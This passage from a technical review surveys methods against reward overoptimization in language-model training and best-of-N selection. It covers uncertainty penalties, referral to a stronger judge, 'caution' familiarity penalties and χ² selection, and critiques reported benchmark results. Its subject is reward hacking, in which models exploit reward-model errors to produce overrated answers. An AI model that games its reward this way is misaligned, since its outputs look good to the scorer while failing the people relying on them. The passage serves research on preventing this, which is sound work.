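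BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where training with a KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize. Staying close to the starting model is therefore a poor substitute for staying where the reward model is reliable. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a related result for models trained first on fixed preference data and then with reinforcement learning. Keeping the model closer to its reference in the first stage did not make the second stage safer when reward hacking came from unfamiliar outputs. This form of conservatism differs from an uncertainty penalty, so the result does not show that such penalties fail.

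### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A system can replace an uncertain reward with a better one instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that compares two answers directly. This avoids the arbitrary constants that make the spread of separate reward scores hard to interpret. The model estimates its uncertainty from the distance to its training data, much as the last-layer method does. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, judges which answer is better or whether they tie. For reinforcement learning, each answer's reward is its average advantage over the other answers to the same prompt.

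Only epistemic uncertainty triggers a referral to a stronger judge, because that judge cannot remove disagreement between people. Methods for estimating reward uncertainty differ in which kind they measure. *RewardUQ* (2026) classifies reward models that predict a mean and a variance as capturing noise in the preferences, so these models would be a poor basis for deciding when to refer.

On RM-Bench, a test in which style often distracts from content, the small model alone was correct 68.0% of the time. Referring the most uncertain 44% of cases to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for referring the same number at random and 88.1% for referring everything. On the hardest part of the test, accuracy rose from 44.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%. The remaining gap comes from errors in cases that were not referred because the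 small model's uncertainty was too low. A penalty based on the same uncertainty would have largely missed those errors too.

The gains in reinforcement learning were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, a model trained without referrals won 28.1% of its comparisons. Referring the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training raised this to 29.8%, and referring a similar number at random gave 28.5%. Xu and colleagues did not compare referral with a penalty or track whether quality fell late in training. Referral has an advantage over any penalty because the judge can raise the score of an unfamiliar answer as well as lower it.

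### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Every penalty on uncertainty suppresses some good answers, because it can rank an unusual answer below a weaker but more familiar one. In best-of-N, the user misses one better answer when this happens. In reinforcement learning, each such ranking makes the language model less likely to write the unusual answer again. The reward model does not change, so its uncertainty about that answer never shrinks, and the language model may stop writing such answers altogether.

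None of the penalty papers measured this loss directly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too conservative, particularly for good answers close to the training data. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, but the resulting gold scores combine the effect of losing good answers with the effect of avoiding bad ones. Zhang and colleagues chose b partly by the reward model's own score on validation prompts. Their evidence on excessive pessimism is the win rates that reference answers also affected.

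BSPO's proof guarantees steady improvement only toward the best policy that uses supported tokens. A correct but rare technical term may be unsupported, and the method then discourages it even in a good answer. BSPO's reward model still ranked unsupported answers better than chance, so treating them all as worst cases discards some information. Raising the threshold to one in 1,000 slowed improvement, possibly because more of the acceptable tokens then counted as unsupported.

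A penalty can also appear to help because it slows training. Zhang and colleagues point out that subtracting from the reward has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and they rescale the reward to compensate. Without this correction, a penalized model may show less overoptimization at a given step only because it has changed less. Comparing models at equal KL divergence, as Zhai and colleagues also did, partly removes this problem.

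The loss is easy to measure in simulations because the gold model can score every answer. Whenever a penalty reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, researchers could check which one has the higher gold score. The share of reversals that favor the worse answer would show how often the penalty does harm, and the average difference in gold score would show how much. Zhang and colleagues already recorded most of the data needed: the gold reward, the reward model's score and the uncertainty of generated answers every ten steps.

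## Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-N selection

Some of the less compute-intensive penalties in reinforcement learning measure how far an answer is from the reward model's training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply the same idea to best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to reproduce what the reward model computes internally on ordinary answers. If the network fails to do this on a new answer, they treat the answer as unfamiliar and lower its score.

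### A network that learns what ordinary answers look like

The method reverses a technique called curiosity, which helps reinforcement learning systems explore. An exploring system gets a bonus wherever a small network fails to predict the output of a fixed one, because such failures mark situations that it has rarely met. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty, which they call caution. It has four steps:

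1. Sample up to 5,000 answers from the language model to a set of training questions.
2. Run each answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting vector T(y).
3. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to output a vector P(y) as close as possible to T(y).
4. Score each new candidate by r(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖², where r is the reward.

The method rescales the reward and the squared error to a mean of zero and a variance of one before combining them. The answers used to train the predictor need no ratings, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward. However, these sampled answers are only a proxy for the reward model's training data. If the language model often writes a kind of answer that is missing from that data, the predictor will still treat it as familiar.

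### Why it can flag an answer that an ensemble accepts

The members of an ensemble can give similar scores to an unfamiliar answer because they extrapolate in the same direction. The predictor's error does not depend on any model's score. Suppose ordinary answers differ only in a feature a, while a second feature b is always zero, and the reward model's tenth layer computes a + b. A predictor trained on these answers learns the right weight for a, but its weight for b keeps its random starting value, say 0.2, because the training answers contain no information about b.

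The reward model then gives an odd answer with a = 1 and b = 3 a score of 4, while the predictor gives it 1.6, so the squared error is 5.76. Five reward models built on the same pretrained network may all add three points for b. Their disagreement would be zero, so an ensemble penalty would not lower the answer's score, but the predictor's error would still be 5.76.

The error would be just as large if b were a sign of excellent answers, since unfamiliarity doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. The method also tends to miss mistakes that look ordinary, such as a wrong year in a translation.

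Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use unfamiliarity in a similar way during reinforcement learning. Their reward model compresses each answer into a vector and learns to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. Miao and colleagues measure distance relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a shift of 2 counts as 2 units where answers typically vary by 1, and as 20 units where they vary by 0.1. They penalize large distances and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space. They observed the outliers with four language models and 15 datasets, so the link between unfamiliarity and overrating does not seem limited to one reward model.

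### Accuracy with up to 512 candidates

Yu and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and scored them with OASST, a small open reward model. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH-500 (harder math) and BigBench-Hard (difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning). The gold score was whether the final answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions.

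The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size and at 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | **13.6** | **11.9** | **22.9** | **22.1** |
| Reward and penalty | **82.6** | **81.1** | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

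On GSM8K, the combination removes most of the decline and reaches a higher peak, so the penalty does more than weaken the selection. Its accuracy ends 1.5 points below that peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising with every increase in N. The 15.5% gain they report is relative, and it compares the combination's peak with the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates. With 512 candidates for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

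Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward provides 8.8 of those 9.6 points. On the two harder sets, adding the reward to the penalty makes the result worse. On BigBench-Hard, it lowers the final accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%.

### Familiar format and correct answers

Yu and colleagues attribute the results on the harder sets to the weakness of the reward model, which relies on superficial signs of quality on those problems. This is plausible, but it does not explain why familiarity should point to correct answers. A predictor trained on grade-school math has learned nothing about BigBench-Hard problems, but it can detect whether an answer looks like an ordinary GSM8K answer.

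Yu and colleagues' own examples suggest that format matters a great deal. The instructions for GSM8K ask for the final number after four number signs. In a question about laundry, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 reasoned at length, reached 50 instead of 100 and left out the required ending. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In a question about rodents in cages, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the required ending from 976th place to first. A check for the four number signs would also have counted against the first answer and in favor of the second. Yu and colleagues also remark that most answers to the easier problems contain the correct result but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty alone filters these out.

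The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard suggests the same thing. Many of its questions offer only a few possible answers, so random guessing would score much higher. Most of the selected responses probably contained no final answer that the grading could recognize, either because of their format or because they reached the 1,024-token limit. If so, a selection rule that prefers complete responses in the usual format would look much more accurate without judging the reasoning any better.

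A simple control that could settle this is to discard every candidate without a properly marked final answer, then choose the remaining one with the highest reward. If that also reached about 81% on GSM8K, the penalty would mostly be a compute-heavy format check, comparable to the language and length checks that prevented collapse in translation. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the predictor must be detecting something besides format. A majority vote over the final answers would be another useful comparison, since it also favours typical answers and needs neither a reward model nor a predictor.

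### Changing the weight, the target and the predictor

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone) on GSM8K. They repeated this with a second version of the penalty, in which the predictor learns to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Weight of the penalty | Peak, reward-model features | Peak, random network | At 512, reward-model features | At 512, random network |
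|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | **78.9** | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | **82.1** | 78.1 | **81.0** | **74.9** |
| 1 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

A penalty weight of 1 leaves out the reward, so the two weights appear to sum to 1. At the best setting, 0.8, the penalty would then count four times as much as the reward. That is strange for a term meant to correct the reward, but it fits the other signs that the selection depends mostly on familiarity.

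With the random network, peak accuracy never exceeds that of the reward alone, although final accuracy rises by up to 3.7 points. Part of that rise could come from weaker selection, because adding noise to the reward also makes extreme choices less likely. The reward model's features are clearly better, probably because they represent aspects of an answer relevant to its score.

A more accurate predictor did not select better answers. Predictors with the reward model's architecture had an average error of 0.127 and ended at 78.4% and 80.2%. Four simpler ones had errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and ended between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the stronger predictors also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so their error no longer shows which answers are unfamiliar. This makes the method awkward to tune, because a developer can't use the predictor's error on ordinary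 answers to choose between designs.

### A theorem for linear rewards

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a much simpler setting. Each answer is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and its true quality is a linear function of its components in certain directions. The learned reward is that same function plus a spurious linear term in the other directions. The penalty is proportional to the predictor's error, which is close to the length of the answer's component in those other directions.

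Let v be the variance of the spurious term divided by the variance of true quality. Plain best-of-N then achieves a share

1/√(1 + v)

of the quality of the truly best candidate. With v = 1, the share is 71% for every N. The quality of the best candidate grows roughly like √(2 log N), so the absolute loss grows without limit. With the penalty, the loss stays below a constant, and its share of the attainable quality shrinks to zero.

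In this setting, the quality of plain best-of-N never declines but rises more slowly than it could (regressional Goodhart), whereas accuracy in the experiments fell. The constant in the bound can also be large. Suppose true quality, the spurious term and every direction have a variance of 1, and the penalty has the smallest strength that the proof allows. With one spurious direction, plain best-of-512 falls 0.89 standard deviations short of the best achievable quality, and the penalty falls at most 0.80 short. With 100 spurious directions, the penalty's limit rises to about 10, a shortfall that plain best-of-N would reach only when N exceeded 10²⁵⁰. The actual shortfall under the penalty may be far below the limit, but with that many directions the theorem gives no reason to prefer the penalty at realistic pool sizes.

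The proof differs from the experiments in two more ways. It assumes that the predictor's training answers contain no spurious component, whereas in the experiments they came from the same language model as the candidates. It also uses a random network as the target, the version that did poorly on GSM8K.

### When more candidates begin to hurt

Accuracy can rise and then fall because correct and wrong answers compete for the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that the scores of correct answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, those of wrong answers have μ₂ and σ₂, and both are normally distributed. The highest of N scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log N). If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes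 the best correct one, at about

N* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is only about 7. A penalty that reduces the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores to 1.3 delays the decline by raising N* to about 260. But if it also reduces the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores by the same amount, N* stays at 7. Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on how differently it treats high-scoring correct and wrong answers, not on how much it lowers scores in general.

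Yano and colleagues use the formula to stop sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two normal distributions to the observed scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. This assumption fails when the reward model generally gives wrong answers higher scores, and the rule could then lead to more sampling when less would be better.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states that average quality, as a function of N, either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. The theorem is meant to cover any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose answers are correct if their score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 40% for a single answer, 61% for the best of 3, 7% for the best of 30 and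 63% for the best of 1,000. The conclusion does hold if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, the usual picture of overoptimization.

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a sample of answers with known true quality. It can set either N or the temperature of soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score) instead of always taking the highest. The researchers tested this on the AlpacaFarm answers that Coste and colleagues had generated, with small reward models trained on noisy labels. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-N reached the peak quality without the later decline. If the reward was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which means choosing at random. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also reports that quality fell at large N with a weak reward model, and that some degree of softening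 then beat plain best-of-N. Both approaches limit how strongly selection depends on all the scores, without estimating which ones are unreliable.

### Pessimism about the whole selection distribution

The method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies pessimism to the distribution from which the system draws its final answer. It looks for the distribution with the highest average reward minus β times its χ² divergence from the language model's own distribution. This divergence is half the average of (w − 1)², where w is the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. The solution is

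w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

with the cutoff c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are mediocre and score 0.5, 9% are good and score 0.8, and 1% are nonsense that the reward model scores 1.0. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is almost certainly nonsense. With β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.62. The method never returns a mediocre answer, and it multiplies the probability of a good one by 9 and that of nonsense by 19. It therefore returns a good answer 81% of the time and nonsense 19% of the time, however many candidates it draws. In practice, it estimates the cutoff from a sample and then accepts each candidate with probability proportional to w.

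The paper assumes that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on ordinary answers. This allows large errors on rare ones. If the model overrates one answer in N by e points and scores all others correctly, then ε² = e²/N, so e = ε√N. Best-of-N has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such answer. The general bound on its loss accordingly has two parts, apart from constants and logarithms:

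C/N + ε√N.

C measures how rare good answers are under the language model. With more candidates, the first part shrinks and the second grows. Even at the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3). The χ² method achieves ε√C, and in the worst case no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. If ε is 0.001, the first rate is 0.01 and the second is about 0.001 for moderate C. For a fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large N.

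The measured advantage is less consistent. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy from that of a single answer. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and the χ² method had the same budget.

| Language model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, χ² method | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | **0.9** | **13.1** | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | **0.3** | **5.9** | 4.8 |
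| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | **4.2** | **63.7** | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | **5.2** | **30.5** | 29.7 |

With OASST, the weaker reward model, the method prevented a loss in all four cases. With the stronger ArmoRM, plain best-of-N was ahead in all four, although only the Mistral-7B difference clearly exceeds the margin of error. The researchers used the best of several values of β but kept N fixed, which favours their method. They report that a well-tuned N gives similar results, and they attribute this to the grading, because best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

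These results give some support to Yu and colleagues' criticism that the χ² method is too conservative. Its factor w depends only on the score, so to guard against a bizarre answer, it must also hold back an ordinary one with the same score. Caution can separate the two, but only if errors are concentrated in unfamiliar answers, whereas the χ² guarantee covers every pattern of errors with the same mean square. In their comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that caution resisted the decline better than the χ² method, soft best-of-N and a version with a random number of candidates. Combining caution with any of these was about as stable as using caution alone. If format explains much of caution's success, the comparison is weaker evidence about conservatism, because the other methods could detect format only through the reward.

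### Win rate as the goal

Average reward may be the wrong target when nobody can observe a true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore study the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by δ, the probability that it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the mean squared error but doesn't change δ or which answer best-of-N selects, so δ is a better error measure than mean squared error for models trained on pairwise comparisons.

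By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Part of its possible loss still grows in proportion to Nδ, so drawing too many candidates is still harmful. Sriraman and Block propose a remedy that needs no estimate of uncertainty. The system draws N candidates and returns a random one from the N/M with the highest rewards. With M = 16 and 1,024 candidates, it picks at random from the top 64. It always picks from the top sixteenth, so the guarantee does not worsen as N grows. Extra candidates also help little, because they reduce the possible loss by at most about 1/N. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

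They also prove that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than this rule on win rate, even with the best β. The method responds to the size of a score difference, but win rate depends only on which score is higher. If two equally common answers score 0.50 and 0.51, the χ² method with β = 0.1 returns the better one only 52.5% of the time. A smaller β would favor the better answer more strongly, but it would also shift more probability to any answers with much higher scores, even if those scores are wrong.

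This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which concerns average quality. Average quality and win rate amount to the same goal when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the math experiments. They differ most when a few answers are very bad. If a system returns an answer slightly better than an ordinary one 95 times out of 100 and a dangerous one the other 5 times, its win rate is 95%, but its average quality may be far below that of an ordinary answer. The case for tuned best-of-N is therefore weakest for texts such as medical leaflets, where the size of a mistake matters most.
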